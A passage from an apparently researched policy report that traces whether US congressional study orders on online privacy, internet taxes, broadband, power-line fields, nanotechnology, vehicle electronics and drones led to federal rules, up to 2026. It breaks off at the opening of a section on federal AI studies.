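Campaigners had been pressing for protection since 1996, and the report added figures to the existing debate. The FTC cited the report in its notice of the final rule. The FTC has since updated the rules on its own authority. In 2013, for example, it extended them to cover location data and the identifiers that companies use to track people across websites.

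*Children's privacy: delivered June 1998 without an order; statute October 1998, first rules November 1999; 0.4 years from delivery to the statute, 1.4 to the rules; traced.*

In May 2000 the FTC tried again with a report on the privacy of internet users in general. It found that 88% of a random sample of sites told visitors something about privacy, up from 14% in 1998. But only 20% at least partly met all four standards the FTC checked: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. The commission voted 3–2 to ask for a general privacy law.

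Congress did not pass a general privacy law. More companies were posting privacy notices, so opponents could argue that they were improving without a law, and the commission's split vote weakened its case for one. A general law was also likely to meet more opposition than one protecting children, because it would have affected almost every business online, and few companies wanted to defend collecting data from young children without their parents' knowledge. In October 2001 Muris, the FTC's new chairman, said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law rather than seeking new legislation.

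*General online privacy: delivered May 2000 without an order; none by December 2026.*

### Online pornography and internet taxes

The spending law that protected children's privacy also created two temporary commissions. One part of the law, the Child Online Protection Act, made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that was harmful to them, unless the sites checked visitors' ages. The act also set up one of the commissions, to compare ways of protecting children. In its October 2000 report, the commission favored public education, better filtering tools for parents and enforcement of existing laws over new restrictions.

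Two months later Congress required schools and libraries to install filters if they received certain federal funds. The commission had not recommended this, and Senator John McCain had proposed it before the commission met. The report had more effect in court. Judges had blocked the age-check law before it could take effect, and in 2004 the Supreme Court kept it blocked. The Court noted that the commission Congress had created in the same Act had found filters more effective than age checks. The commission's finding thus helped to defeat the law, much as the study of food labels later helped to defeat part of USDA's rule.

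*Online child protection: ordered October 1998; delivered October 2000; study-only; statute on school and library filters December 2000; 2.2 years from order, 0.2 from delivery; followed.*

Another law, signed nine days after the spending law, ordered a study of the same problem from the National Academy of Sciences. Dick Thornburgh, a former attorney general, led the panel, which reported in May 2002. The panel concluded that no single technology or law would solve the problem. It compared filters to fences around swimming pools, which help but do not replace teaching children to swim. It described the advantages and drawbacks of various measures but did not urge Congress to adopt any particular law.

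*Online pornography: ordered October 1998; delivered May 2002; study-only; none traced by December 2026.*

The other temporary commission considered how to tax online trade, and Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years while it did so. The commission could make a formal recommendation only if two-thirds of its 19 members agreed. Businesses and officials who opposed taxes disagreed with state and local leaders who feared losing revenue, and only a bare majority supported the report the commission delivered in April 2000. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The harder question of whether states could make distant online sellers collect sales tax remained open until the Supreme Court allowed it in 2018.

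*Internet taxes: ordered October 1998; delivered April 2000; study-only, with a temporary tax ban; ban made permanent February 2016; 17.3 years from order, 15.9 from delivery; followed.*

### The National Broadband Plan

In the economic stimulus law of February 2009, Congress gave the FCC a year to write a plan for bringing fast internet access to everyone in the country. The FCC published the National Broadband Plan in March 2010, a month late. Unlike the temporary commissions, the FCC could turn much of its own advice into rules.

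The plan contained more than 200 recommendations. About half were for the FCC itself, and the rest were for Congress, other federal agencies, and state and local governments. In April 2010 the FCC published an agenda of more than 60 proceedings and other actions to carry out the plan. Some of these actions covered several recommendations, and others were not rulemakings.

Several of the proceedings ended in binding rules. In April 2011 the FCC required mobile companies to let competitors' customers use their data networks on reasonable commercial terms. On the same day it set deadlines for utilities to let broadband companies attach cables to their poles. In October 2011 it began to move subsidies for rural telephone service to broadband. Federal appeals courts upheld all three sets of rules.

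The FCC had proposed or asked for comments on versions of all three before Congress ordered the plan. It raised data roaming and pole attachments in 2007 and had been trying to reform payments between telephone companies since 2001. The plan made these proceedings more urgent and gave the FCC a published argument for finishing them.

Other recommendations had mixed results. The FCC wanted television viewers to be able to buy their own set-top boxes instead of renting them from cable companies. It opened an inquiry in 2010 and proposed rules in 2016, but never adopted them. The FCC also needed Congress's permission to pay television stations for giving up airwaves that mobile companies could use, and Congress granted it in a February 2012 law. The same law rejected the plan's advice to auction another block of airwaves to commercial companies, and reserved that block for police and fire services.

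Three weeks after the plan came out, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC's implied authority did not allow it to stop the cable company Comcast from slowing certain internet traffic. The FCC had relied on the same kind of authority for parts of the plan, and it had to find firmer legal grounds before it could regulate broadband providers.

*National Broadband Plan: ordered February 2009; delivered March 2010; study-only, by an agency with power to regulate; first major rules published May 2011; 2.2 years from order, 1.1 from delivery; traced, for rulemakings already under way.*

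## Power-line fields, nanotechnology and vehicle electronics: studies that produced no rule of their own

Three lesser-known examples help correct the bias towards studies that led to famous laws. Congress ordered research on power-line fields in 1992, regular reviews of nanotechnology research in 2003 and an examination of car electronics in 2012. None led to a binding rule, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later wrote one on nanotechnology for separate reasons.

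A study can end without a rule because it finds too little harm to justify one, because the responsible agency lacks the legal power to regulate or prefers not to use it, or because Congress loses interest before anyone acts. Having no rule is sensible if the technology is fairly harmless, but inaction by an agency or Congress can leave a real danger in place. The reasons also overlap, because weak evidence of harm makes it easier for agencies and Congress to drop the subject.

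### Power lines

Power lines, house wiring and electrical appliances produce weak electric and magnetic fields. Few people worried about them until 1979, when Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported a possible link between childhood cancer deaths and living near distribution lines. More than a decade of further studies did not settle the matter. In the Energy Policy Act of October 1992, Congress ordered a research programme. The Department of Energy handled the funding and the engineering research. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the National Institutes of Health, ran the health research and had to report to Congress on the risks.

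Unlike most mandated studies, this one paid for new experiments. NIEHS received $30.1 million from the programme, which electricity companies helped fund, and added $14.5 million of its own. It spent the money on laboratory work because good studies of human populations were already under way and it had too little time to start more. In 1997 Congress extended the programme by a year, to the end of 1998. A House committee amendment in *House Report 105-60* cut the authorised budget from $65 million to $46 million.

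Studies of people showed a small but fairly consistent increase in childhood leukaemia, and in one form of adult leukaemia among workers with high exposure. Experiments on animals and cells, however, showed no consistent effect, and none found more leukaemia in exposed animals. Studies of people can mislead if those living near power lines differ from others in some way that researchers have not measured. Experimenters can control such differences, so the laboratory results counted heavily against the idea that the fields cause cancer. But nobody had found another explanation for the pattern in people.

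In June 1998 NIEHS brought together 30 scientists to judge the evidence on power-line fields. None thought it strong enough to call the fields a known or probable cause of cancer, but 19 of the 28 voting members chose the weaker label "possible". NIEHS told Congress in *Health Effects from Exposure to Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1999) that the fields could not be recognised as entirely safe, but that the evidence was "insufficient to warrant aggressive regulatory concern".

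The report also estimated how large the danger would be if it were real. About five in every 10,000 American children develop leukaemia before the age of 15. If the fields caused 5% to 15% of those cases, as several researchers had calculated, they would account for 2.5 to 7.5 cases per 100,000 children by that age. The range of statistical uncertainty in those calculations included zero.

NIEHS also had practical objections to strict rules. Nobody knew which feature of the fields might be harmful, so a limit on their average strength might not reduce the risk. Changes to the electricity supply could also create new dangers, such as electrocution or fire. The institute therefore advised against burying all power lines or setting stringent standards for appliances. It preferred public education, careful siting of new lines and cheap changes to equipment.

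The federal government still does not limit people's exposure to fields from power lines. Florida and New York had already limited the fields at the edge of the land beneath transmission lines, mainly to keep new lines from producing stronger fields than existing ones. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, also classed the magnetic fields as possibly carcinogenic, which supported the judgement that NIEHS had given Congress.

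Weak evidence best explains the lack of a rule. NIEHS could not have issued one, and it left any regulation to agencies with experience of reducing exposure. Congress let the programme lapse four months before the report arrived, and the U.S. Code now omits the section that created it. However, neither the agencies nor Congress had a strong case for regulation, so their inaction does not show that they ignored the study. Like the FTC's report on a do-not-e-mail registry, the study advised against regulating and gave sound reasons.

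*Power-line fields: ordered October 1992; delivered May 1999; study-only; none by December 2026, on the study's advice.*

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size a substance can behave differently. Gold, for example, can look red or purple. Such changes make the materials useful, but they may also make a substance harmful even if larger particles of it are not.

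The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President Bush signed on 3 December 2003, was mainly about funding research. It also ordered an outside review of the federal research programme every three years by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The council's *Statement of Task* shows that Congress wanted to know what the programme had achieved and whether it had met its goals, and a review of that kind is unlikely to recommend a safety rule.

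The same Act required a one-time study that came closer to the question of regulation. The Council had to assess whether responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or other strategies. The subjects reflected fears of the time and included machines that could copy themselves and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence. The Council covered this in its first review, in 2006, and called for more research on health and environmental effects.

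EPA handled nanoscale materials separately, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires a company to notify the agency before making a chemical that is not on EPA's inventory. EPA had reviewed more than 170 nanoscale materials through these notices and restricted exposure to some of them. But it treated a nanoscale form of a chemical already on the inventory as an existing chemical, so a company could start selling one without telling the agency.

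To fill the gap, EPA first asked companies to volunteer information. Between January 2008 and December 2009, 31 companies and associations reported on 132 nanoscale substances. EPA estimated that this covered only about 10% of the nanoscale substances that might be on the market. In April 2015 it proposed to require reporting, and on 12 January 2017 it published the final rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*.

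The rule requires most manufacturers and processors to report once on each distinct form of a nanoscale material. They must describe its identity, the quantity they make, how workers and others might be exposed to it, and any health information they already have. They do not have to test the material or wait for EPA's approval, and companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt. EPA wanted the information so that it could decide later whether to do more, and it stressed that it was not assuming the materials were harmful.

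The rule did not rely on the National Research Council's reviews. EPA issued it under section 8(a) of the 1976 law, which lets the agency demand reports that it may reasonably require. The reviews do not appear among the 14 references in the final rule or the 29 in EPA's 2015 proposal of the same title. For evidence of possible harm, EPA cited sources such as a 2009 report from the federal institute for workplace safety research and another from a committee advising the European Commission.

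The federal research programme itself had some influence on the rule. EPA took the 1–100 nanometre range from the programme's definition, and its staff helped lead one of the programme's workshops on managing risk. The reviews may also have encouraged some of the safety research that EPA used, but the rule's record contains no sign of this.

Of the three reasons for having no rule, a finding of little harm fits nanotechnology least well. The reviews were mostly about the quality of the research programme, and scientists did not yet know enough to say how dangerous the materials were. EPA already had the power to collect information, but it began with a voluntary scheme and did not finish the compulsory one until seven years after the voluntary one ended. Congress's attention also faded. The Act's funding authorisations for individual agencies ended with fiscal year 2008, according to the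 Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. In January 2017 Congress reduced the reviews to one every four years.

*Nanotechnology: ordered December 2003; first review delivered 2006; study-only, repeated; reporting rule January 2017 under separate authority; 13.1 years from order, about 10 from delivery; followed.*

### Vehicle electronics

In 2009 and 2010, reports of Toyota cars accelerating without warning raised fears that electronic faults were to blame. Investigators found no such fault, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, paid the National Research Council to study how it should oversee vehicle electronics. By 2012 a typical car contained about 50 electronic control units and 100 million lines of software, and the Council warned in its report that year that nobody could test complex software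 exhaustively. It advised NHTSA to build up its expertise and take part in writing industry standards.

In July 2012, Congress told NHTSA to examine within two years whether electronic systems in passenger vehicles needed safety standards, and then to report on the most important areas. The agency missed the deadline. It asked for public comments three months after the examination was due (NHTSA, 2014), and its list of reports to Congress dates the finished study to January 2016.

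NHTSA's *Electronic Systems Performance in Passenger Motor Vehicles* (2015) gave priority to the systems that control a car's movement: propulsion, braking and steering. It concluded that the agency "does not find a clear need for immediate new regulations" beyond the rules it was already working on. It reached a different position on each of the subjects that Congress had listed:

| Subject | NHTSA's position |
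|---|---|
| Electronic components and how they interact | Continue research; carmakers were voluntarily adopting ISO 26262, an international standard for designing safe electronics |
| Protection against hacking | Guidelines would be more practical than test standards, which would soon be out of date |
| Interference from the surroundings, such as radio signals | No need for regulation beyond the industry's voluntary standards |

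The conclusion is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. NHTSA had looked at recalls, drivers' complaints and crash records, but those databases were not designed to identify electronic failures. A software fault may leave no physical trace, so an investigator can easily mistake it for a driver's error. The agency admitted these limits and planned research on better recording devices. Half of the 40 organisations and individuals that commented were carmakers, their suppliers or industry associations. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, was among the sceptics and warned the agency not to neglect the electronics already in cars while it prepared for self-driving ones.

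Hacking was a more immediate worry. In 2015 two security researchers showed they could remotely take control of an ordinary car, and the manufacturer recalled up to 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. NHTSA described the recall as the first of its kind but still preferred guidelines to a rule.

NHTSA was also unsure whether it could impose a process standard, which would regulate how a company designs and checks its systems. Its safety standards normally set a test that the finished vehicle must pass, and manufacturers certify for themselves that it does. Such tests work better for seat belts than for software, which may fail only in a rare combination of circumstances. The administration therefore asked Congress to clarify NHTSA's authority in a proposed transport bill, but the transport law passed in December 2015 did not do so.

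All three reasons therefore contributed. The study found no clear evidence of harm, but its data could easily have missed it. It was unclear whether NHTSA had the authority to write the kind of rule that might have worked best, and the agency did not seem eager to write any other kind. Congress kept some interest in the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017) mentions proposed legislation for federal standards against hacking, but none of it became law.

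NHTSA published voluntary guidance on cybersecurity in 2016. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from internet-connected cars, but it acted under its national security powers, out of concern about foreign governments rather than faulty electronics.

The study did contribute to work on automated driving. In the report, NHTSA predicted that any requirements or guidelines for existing electronics would help provide a foundation for more automated vehicles. The agency's priority plan for 2015 to 2017 listed the safety of electronic control systems as one of three research areas for those vehicles. In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on possible safety rules for automated driving, including rules on how companies manage risk during design, a kind of regulation that in 2015 it had been unsure it could impose. The research may eventually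 help shape a rule, but by then other events, including crashes involving automated cars, will have contributed much more.

*Vehicle electronics: ordered July 2012; delivered January 2016; study-only; none traced by December 2026.*

### A direct order: rear visibility

By comparison, Congress also ordered NHTSA outright to write a rule. In February 2008 President Bush signed a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had accidentally reversed over him. It required the agency to expand the area that drivers must be able to see behind their vehicles and to issue the final rule within three years.

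The deadline was 28 February 2011. NHTSA published a proposal in December 2010, but the secretary of transportation repeatedly postponed the deadline, as the Act allowed, eventually to January 2015. Cost was the main difficulty. In practice, the rule would require a camera and a screen in every new car, at a total cost of more than $500 million a year. NHTSA expected the rule to save 58 to 69 lives a year once all vehicles had the equipment, but estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits it could express in money.

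In September 2013 parents and safety groups sued to force the department to act. NHTSA released the final rule on 31 March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case, and published it in the Federal Register a week later. All new passenger vehicles had to comply by May 2018.

The comparison is imperfect because Congress had also ordered a study of these accidents, in a 2005 transport law, and NHTSA delivered it in 2006. By 2008, lawmakers had some evidence about the danger and the available technology. They had also made the main decision themselves, so NHTSA could argue about the details and the date but could not conclude that no rule was necessary.

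The rear-visibility rule was about three years late, roughly twice the delay of the electronics report, so a direct order from Congress does not ensure speed. It does not always produce a rule either. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes tyre rules that Congress had ordered and NHTSA had not issued. But because the law required the rear-visibility rule, the parents could ask a court to make NHTSA finish it. Nobody could have sued over the missing rule on vehicle electronics, because NHTSA had done everything Congress asked once it delivered its report.

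*Rear visibility: ordered February 2008; direct order for a rule, due February 2011; final rule April 2014; 6.1 years from order.*

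## Drones: plans, a privacy study, and a ban with a deadline, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2024, Congress ordered plans, reports and rules on drones in six laws or their accompanying documents. Most of the orders went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and it missed nearly every deadline. Officials did meet one deadline. Under that order, the equipment of two Chinese drone makers would automatically go on a restricted list if security agencies did not review the companies within a year.

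| Order | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 Act: national plan for drones | 10 November 2012 | November 2013 |
| 2012 Act: final rule on small drones | 18 months after the plan reached Congress | June 2016 |
| 2012 Act: drones integrated into the airspace | 30 September 2015 | Still incomplete |
| 2014 spending act, explanatory statement: privacy study | Before the rules on integration | Apparently never published |
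| 2016 Act, section 2202: report on remote identification | 15 July 2017 | A committee reported in September 2017 instead |
| 2016 Act, section 2202: regulations or guidance | One year after the report | Rule in January 2021 |
| 2016 Act, section 2209: process for restricting flights near sensitive sites | January 2017 | Proposal in May 2026 |
| 2024 Act, section 930: proposed rule on flights beyond the operator's sight | September 2024 | August 2025 |
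| 2024 Act, section 930: final rule | 7 December 2026 | Under White House review on 3 December 2026 |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1709: review of Chinese drone makers | 23 December 2025 | 21 December 2025 |

### The 2012 plan and the small-drone rule

Before 2012, American businesses had almost no legal way to fly a drone. The law treated drones as aircraft, so a company needed an airworthiness certificate and a licensed pilot. The company also had to follow rules written for aircraft with people on board, including one that required the aircraft to carry its flight manual.

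President Obama signed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act on 14 February 2012. It required the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to plan for civil drones to share the airspace safely with other aircraft. The plan had to cover the rules the department would need to write, according to the U.S. Code's *Integration of civil unmanned aircraft systems into national airspace system*.

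Under the Act, the final rule on small drones was due 18 months after the department sent Congress the plan, so a late plan also pushed back the rule's deadline. If the department had sent the plan by its February 2013 deadline, the rule would have been due in August 2014. It sent the plan in November 2013, which moved the rule's deadline to May 2015.

In the meantime, section 333 of the Act let the department decide whether some low-risk drones could fly safely before the rules were ready. The FAA used this power to exempt companies one at a time from the requirements for ordinary aircraft. It granted the first exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television companies, and had granted more than 5,000 by the time the rule took effect. Companies with exemptions used drones for work such as photographing property, surveying crops and inspecting infrastructure. This process was slow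 and awkward, but it probably eased the pressure on the FAA, because the businesses that most wanted a rule could already fly.

The FAA proposed the rule in February 2015 and published the final version on 28 June 2016. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business, normally in daylight, below 400 feet and within sight. Operators could apply for a waiver of most of these limits. In a later proposal, *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), the FAA says the rule opened the airspace to the vast majority of routine small-drone flights.

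The rule matches one of the goals in the national plan, routine flight by small civil drones within sight of the operator. But the FAA had started work on the subject well before the Act, setting up an advisory committee on small drones in 2008 that made its recommendations in 2009. The 2012 Act gave the FAA a deadline and a clearer legal basis for dropping the airworthiness certificate requirement, and these probably mattered more than the plan.

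*Small drones: ordered February 2012; delivered November 2013; linked rule; final rule June 2016; 4.4 years from order, 2.6 from delivery; traced, for a rule already under way.*

Congress set a deadline of September 2015 for integration, the larger goal. The department's inspector general warned in June 2014 that the FAA would miss it. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* says the agency "continues to work toward full integration". No single rule could have met the deadline, because integration was a condition of the whole airspace and depended on technology that did not yet exist, such as reliable systems for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

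The FAA moved much faster on drone registration. In October 2015, expecting many people to receive drones at Christmas, it announced that owners would have to register them. It published a binding rule on 16 December without a mandated study or prior public comment. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for hobbyists because the 2012 Act barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

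### The privacy study

The 2012 Act did not mention privacy, although cheap flying cameras raised obvious questions about it. In March 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, joined more than 100 other organisations and experts in asking the FAA to write privacy rules for drones.

In January 2014, in the explanatory statement accompanying the year's spending act, Congress told the FAA to study how existing privacy law applied to drones flown by governments and private users, identify gaps, and recommend what federal agencies should do. The negotiators wanted the study well before the FAA finished its rules for integrating drones into the national airspace.

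The FAA published the small-drone rule in 2016 without the privacy study Congress had ordered, and no finished study appears to have been published since. Like the 2013 instruction to the FBI, the order was not enforceable in court, and the appropriations committees evidently did not press the FAA hard enough to finish the study.

In November 2014 the FAA refused EPIC's request for drone privacy rules, saying that privacy was not an immediate safety concern. In its 2016 rule it said that privacy was outside the scope of the rulemaking because its job was safety. President Obama had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in February 2015 to bring companies and campaigners together to work on privacy, and they agreed on a set of voluntary practices in May 2016.

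*Drone privacy, FAA study: ordered January 2014; apparently never delivered; study-only; none by December 2026.*

In March 2015 EPIC also challenged the FAA's refusal in court, 125 days after the agency issued it. The law allowed 60 days, so in May 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenge as too late. EPIC's second claim was that the proposed small-drone rule lacked privacy protections. The court dismissed it as too early because the rule was not yet final.

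EPIC sued again after the final rule was issued. In June 2018 the same court dismissed the case because EPIC had not shown that the rule was likely to injure any of its members. In a third case EPIC sought records from an FAA advisory committee on drones, and in 2021 the court held that the open-government law did not cover the committee's subgroups. No court decided whether the FAA had to write privacy rules. Privacy harms from drones are hard to challenge in court before they happen, since people can seldom show that a particular drone will film them.

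Congress tried again in the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018, this time asking GAO to review privacy and drones. GAO reported in September 2020 on unsettled legal questions, including how far existing privacy law covered drones. Unlike the FAA, GAO had no power to regulate. Congress did not pass a drone privacy law after the report.

*Drone privacy, GAO review: ordered October 2018; delivered September 2020; study-only; none by December 2026.*

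### Remote identification

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium usually cannot tell who is flying it. In section 2202 of the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act, signed on 15 July 2016, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on standards for identifying drones and their owners from a distance. The FAA also had to consider whether requirements should differ by type of flight and whether a public online database of drones and their operators was feasible.

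The report on the standards was due in a year. The FAA then had to issue "regulations or guidance, as appropriate" within a year of delivering it. This order was weaker than an ordinary linked rule because non-binding guidance would have satisfied it. It also repeated the flaw in the 2012 Act, because the second deadline started only when the FAA delivered the report.

Rupprecht Law, a firm that advises drone operators, says the FAA did not do what the section required. The agency dropped RTCA, the standards organisation Congress had told it to consult, and set up its own advisory committee of companies, police bodies and others. The committee finished its report in September 2017.

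Even so, the FAA proposed a binding rule in December 2019, received about 53,000 comments, and published the final version on 15 January 2021. A drone must broadcast its identity, its position and the position of its control station or take-off point, in a form that people nearby can receive on an ordinary phone. The FAA had also proposed that drones send this information over the internet, but dropped that requirement after objections about cost and poor coverage.

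The rule can be traced to the committee's report because the FAA's record draws on it, although the report that Congress asked for never arrived. The security agencies were probably the stronger influence. They resisted wider use of drones until police could identify the aircraft, and the FAA said in 2019 that it would not allow routine flights over people until it had finished a rule on identification. Drone companies therefore needed the rule to get the wider use they wanted. Hobbyists had no such reason to want it. Tyler Brennan, who ran a shop for drone racers, sued, arguing that the rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in July 2022, holding that people who fly drones in the open generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their location.

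*Remote identification: ordered July 2016; delivered September 2017, by a committee; linked rule, which guidance could have satisfied; final rule January 2021; 4.5 years from order, 3.3 from delivery; traced.*

### Flights near sensitive sites

Section 2209 of the same Act set a deadline without ordering a study. The department had 180 days to set up a process through which the operators of places such as power stations, oil refineries and amusement parks could ask the FAA to restrict drone flights nearby. The FAA missed the deadline, which fell in January 2017.

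In 2018, Representative Denham of California, in *Amendment to H.R. 4*, asked for a draft rule by the end of the year and for railways to be added to the list. The law enacted that year added railways and gave the FAA until March 2019 to publish a proposal, but the FAA missed that date too. In 2024, Congress added state prisons, where smugglers were using drones to deliver drugs and phones.

The FAA finally published a proposal on 6 May 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM* (2026) put its length at 181 pages. The proposed process has several steps:

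1. The operator of an eligible site applies, describing drone activity nearby, the site's weak points and the security measures it has already taken.
2. The FAA weighs the request against the public's right to use the airspace.
3. If the request passes, the FAA publishes it for at least 30 days of comment.
4. The FAA grants or refuses the restriction, which for most sites would cover the property up to 400 feet.

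Commercial operators that met certain safety requirements could still cross a standard zone if they broadcast their identity, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. Entering a stricter type of zone, mainly for military and intelligence sites, would require permission. The FAA estimated that the scheme would cost $21 million to $31 million a year if about 9,000 sites took part.

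The restriction would mainly keep law-abiding operators away, which would make the others easier to spot. It would not physically stop anyone. In July 2020 officials found a drone trailing a copper wire near an electrical substation in Pennsylvania, apparently meant to cause a short circuit, and the FAA concedes that a no-fly zone would not necessarily deter people with such intentions.

The delay had several causes. Site owners wanted restrictions, while drone companies feared a patchwork of closed airspace. The FAA describes a "natural tension" between the order and the agency's duty to keep the airspace open. The most sensitive places did not have to wait, because the FAA could already use its security powers to close the airspace over military bases and other federal sites. The proposal appeared after President Trump told the FAA in June 2025 to publish a final rule as soon as practicable.

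The FAA extended the comment period to 5 August 2026 at the request of the New York attorney general's office (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*). The agency had not published a final rule by early December. Congress had directly ordered this regulation, as it had NHTSA's rear-visibility rule, but the FAA took almost ten years to reach the stage that NHTSA had reached in under three.

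*Sensitive sites: ordered July 2016; direct order for a rule, due January 2017; proposal May 2026; no final rule by December 2026.*

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The 2016 rule requires operators to keep their drones in view. This prevents most long-distance uses, such as delivering parcels or inspecting a pipeline, unless the FAA approves the flight individually. In June 2021 the agency set up an advisory committee on the problem, and in March 2022 the committee recommended a new set of rules.

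In section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, signed on 16 May, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months from the proposal to finish it. Congress did not ask for another study. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. As with sensitive sites, the proposal came shortly after a presidential order. In June 2025 President Trump had given the agency 30 days to produce it.

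Part 108 would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds that fly at or below 400 feet. It would make companies responsible for safe operation and rely less on individual pilots. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, Badgi (2026) expects large benefits for emergency services, inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right.

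The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Pilots ordinarily avoid other aircraft by watching for them, which does not work when the other aircraft is a small drone. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that did not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to these drones in some circumstances, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to hear more about this, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid collisions.

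The FAA's delay in publishing the proposal again gave it more time, because the second deadline ran from the date of publication. If the FAA had met the September 2024 date, the final rule would have been due in January 2026 instead of on 7 December 2026. The White House's regulatory review office received the final rule on 10 July and had not released it by 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

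*Flights beyond sight: ordered May 2024; direct order for a rule, due December 2026; proposal August 2025; no final rule by 5 December 2026.*

### The default trigger

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker. American officials worried that its products could send images and location data to the Chinese government, or that a software update could disable them. DJI denied that its drones were a threat. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to add the company's equipment directly to the FCC's Covered List, but the Senate did not pass it.

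The compromise was section 1709 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. It gave a national security agency one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, posed an unacceptable risk. *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the FCC had to add the equipment to the list if an agency found such a risk or if none decided in time.

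The Covered List affects drone makers because drones communicate by radio. A company generally needs the FCC's authorisation before it can import or sell a new radio device in the United States, and the FCC's rules bar the agency from authorising anything on the list. Models that already have authorisation can stay on sale.

DJI needed the review finished, and during 2025 it publicly asked several agencies to begin. The agencies had little reason to hurry. If they did nothing, DJI's equipment would go on the list, as many supporters of the provision had wanted. Clearing DJI would have taken work and exposed an official to political attack.

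The default did not take effect, because on 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a formal determination that the equipment was an unacceptable risk. The FCC added it to the list the next day. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites that determination as the basis for the listing. Congress had asked for a decision by "an appropriate national security agency", and the FCC reasoned that the group's determination met this requirement because several such agencies had agreed with it.

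The deadline still explains much of the timing, and Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, says section 1709 prompted the determination. But the agencies went further than Congress had required. They found that all foreign-made drones and critical parts, such as batteries, motors and flight controllers, posed an unacceptable risk. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, called the action much broader than expected. Section 1709 had named two companies, and Congress had not ordered a review of drones from France or Japan. The wider ban came from President Trump's policy of building up American drone manufacturing, which the determination cites repeatedly.

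DJI and Autel are nevertheless in a worse position than other foreign drone makers. The FCC listed most drones by place of manufacture, so other foreign firms could avoid the listing by moving production to the United States. It listed DJI's and Autel's equipment by company, so theirs would stay on the list even if they made it there.

The determination is thin as a study. Its published evidence consists mostly of government guidance, executive orders, congressional hearings and news reports about drones in wars, smuggling and attacks on crowds. It describes general dangers, including foreign laws that can compel companies to hand over data, but reports no technical examination of a DJI or Autel drone. The agencies may have had classified evidence, but the public record does not establish whether these products do what their critics feared.

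The government narrowed the ban in January 2026, when the FCC updated the list after the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, found that certain foreign drones and parts did not currently pose unacceptable risks. The December determination had allowed for such exceptions. Goodwin Procter's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination* describes the January update.

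DJI is on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military, and the department is barred from contracting with companies on that list. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, that an appeals court told a lower court on 14 August 2026 to reconsider the listing. The lower court had looked only at the unclassified record, in which the appeals judges found no stated reason for believing that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. DJI remains on the list while the lower court examines the classified evidence.

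The ruling does not affect the FCC's list, but it suggests that a default trigger is unusually strong in one respect, because it requires no finding that a court could ask an agency to justify. If a court set aside the December determination, the wider ban would lose its basis. DJI and Autel would probably stay on the list, because the year would then have passed without a valid decision.

*Chinese drone makers: ordered December 2024; delivered 21 December 2025; default trigger, not used; FCC listing 22 December 2025; 1.0 years from order, one day from delivery; traced, with a wider ban that Congress had not ordered.*

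## Federal AI studies that have reported, 2018 to 2026

Congress did not attach a default trigger to any of its early studies of artificial intelligence. Between August 2018 and January 2021 it ordered a commission on AI and national security, several reports on deepfakes, a report on using AI against harmful online content, and studies of computing resources and jobs. It also told federal bodies to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and guidance on the government's use of AI. Many of the resulting recommendations now apply to federal agencies, but none has become a federal rule on how private companies develop AI.

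### The National Security Commission on AI

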